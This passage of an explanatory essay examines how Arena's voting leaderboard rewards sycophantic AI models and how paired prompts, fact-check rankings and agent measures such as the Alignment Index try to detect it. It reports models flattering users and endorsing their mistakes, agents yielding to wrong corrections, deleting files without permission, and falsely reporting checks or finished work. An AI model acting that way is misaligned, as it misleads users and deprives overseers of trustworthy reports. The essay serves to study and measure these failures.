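Arena could instead publish separate scores for prompts in which the user is mistaken, which would show differences that the overall rating hides. In the earlier example, the flatterer and the candid model would tie among users who were right, but the flatterer would lead by 63 points among users who were wrong. A model that does much better with mistaken users than with others is probably telling them what they want to hear.

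But a leaderboard restricted to prompts from mistaken users would be misleading as a ranking, because those users cast all the votes and would put models that flatter them at the top. Evaluators would have to treat a high score as a warning sign or have someone other than the user choose the winner. An outside judge with an answer key could record how often each model corrects users who are wrong and how often it confirms what users get right.

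Separate scores also need many votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can join the leaderboard once it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating. If a quarter of prompts contain a claim and a fifth of those claims are wrong, only 50 of those 1,000 votes would come from mistaken users. A score based on those 50 votes would have a margin of error of about 96 points in either direction. With 30,000 votes in total, the margin would still be about 18 points.

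Fixed paired prompts avoid this shortage because evaluators write the prompts and nobody has to vote. Evaluators ask each question with and without a stated opinion, then compare the answers. The opinion can be right or wrong. Sharma and colleagues used this method on models from 2023. Adding "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure" reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

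These prompts can also include information that Arena voters don't normally give a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than the same model does in an anonymous battle.

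Developers can train models on fixed prompts once they are public, and prompts that researchers write may not resemble what people ask. Evaluators could reduce both problems by regularly drawing new questions from real Arena conversations and having someone rewrite each one from the opposite point of view. This would be more reliable than any correction to the votes for measuring how far a model adapts to its user. The votes would still be needed because they also reflect whether replies are clear, useful and pleasant to read.

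### Adding fact-checks to the votes

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with the factual accuracy of models' replies. Arena extracts the claims in a sample of replies, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins a separate "factuality" battle, by a margin that depends on the difference between the two averages. Arena then fits the ratings to both kinds of battle, weighting votes at 75% and factuality at 25%.

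Arena had checked more than two million claims by the time it launched the ranking. Across models, scores for factuality and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, so votes evidently don't reflect much of what fact-checkers find. Anthropic's models tended to do better on votes, and OpenAI's newest models on factuality.

This penalises a model for endorsing a false claim, although it doesn't control for agreement. Suppose a flattering model wins 59% of votes against an equally good model and averages 40% in the factuality battles. Its combined result is 0.75 × 59% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 54%, so its lead falls from 63 points to 30. It would lose its lead completely only if it averaged less than 23% on factuality.

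The checks also miss some kinds of agreement. Arena verifies only objective claims, so the checks don't cover the invalid moral and interpersonal claims for which voters' preference for agreement was largest. A reply with no checkable claims also ties with one whose claims are true. In the opening example about vaccines, the evasive assistant could tie with the one that stated the scientific consensus, unless the checkers treated "complex and still debated" as a false claim. A tie would leave the decision to the votes, and the voter in that example believes that vaccines cause autism.

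Most visitors also don't see the factuality ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the standard leaderboard ranks models on preference alone, and that users have to select the factuality ranking from a menu of corrections.

### When votes become a target

A small preference for agreement matters more if developers train models to win votes. OpenAI had a similar problem with user ratings in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

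The same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused a dispute about Arena itself, because the version Meta submitted was not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the public version to the site.

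The Maverick episode shows that a company can tune a model for votes, but it doesn't show that the model won them by agreeing with users. The experimental version fell in rank when Chen and colleagues controlled for style, tone and emojis, so at least part of its appeal came from how it wrote. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often the two versions endorsed users' mistakes, though the published battles would be a good place to start.

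Companies can also tune for votes by testing several versions in private and releasing the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for allowing undisclosed private tests and selective reporting of scores, and for giving some companies much more data than others. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that a claimed benefit of more than 100 points came from a simulation with arbitrary numbers. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes inflates a score by about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

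That estimate is plausible for versions that are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions should score roughly 14 points too high by chance. New votes will correct this because the error is random. But if a version won because it agreed with people more, new voters will favor it for the same reason. Its lead will persist and appear in Arena's statistics as a real improvement.

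Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Its April 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions, but if a company releases a different model from the one it gave Arena early access to, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. These rules would prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode, but they don't stop a company from releasing the agreeable version to everyone.

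Removing the effect of agreement on votes wouldn't eliminate sycophancy in models either, because votes aren't its only source. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the stage that uses people's preferences. Some forms increased during this stage, but the model was already sycophantic at the start of it. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier stages of training probably contributed.

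Automated judges can also add to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

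### From votes to conduct

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Users don't compare two replies. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and measures what happens, so differences between models can't come from users choosing their favourites. The first version averaged five measures:

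| Measure | What counts in a model's favour | Depends on the user's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as successful | Yes |
| Praise and complaints | The user praises the work more than they criticise it | Yes |
| Steerability | The user accepts the model's response to a correction | Yes |
| Recovery from errors | The model quickly fixes a failed command | No |
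| Invented tools | The model doesn't try to use tools that don't exist | No |

Three of the five measures can still reward agreement. Steerability is the clearest case, because a user's correction may be wrong. If a user insists on a faulty spreadsheet formula, an agent that gives in can get credit for being steerable, while one that politely refuses may get a complaint. Arena found that agents that push back usually give way under further pressure. But users have more chances to discover a mistake in an agent's work than in a chat, for example when a program crashes, so their approval is probably better evidence here than in a single vote.

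Arena has revised these measures several times. Since September, models have also earned steerability credit for getting things right without being corrected, and Arena updated the definitions again in November. By late November, its agent leaderboards included separate ones for alignment, steering and task outcome, as Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows.

The alignment ranking is the closest of these to a measure of trustworthiness. Arena introduced it in October 2026 as the Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It counts failures such as taking unauthorised actions, making false attributions and claiming that unfinished work is done. Arena says that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or report checks they never made.

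A false report that everything works would please most users, at least until they found out, so a vote taken right afterwards could reward it. The Alignment Index counts such a report as a failure whether or not the user is happy, so in that respect agreement affects its scores much less than it affects the original leaderboard's. But the failures Arena names in announcing the index don't include endorsing a user's mistake. An agent could stay within its permissions, describe its work honestly and still build a spreadsheet around a faulty formula because the user seemed sure of it.
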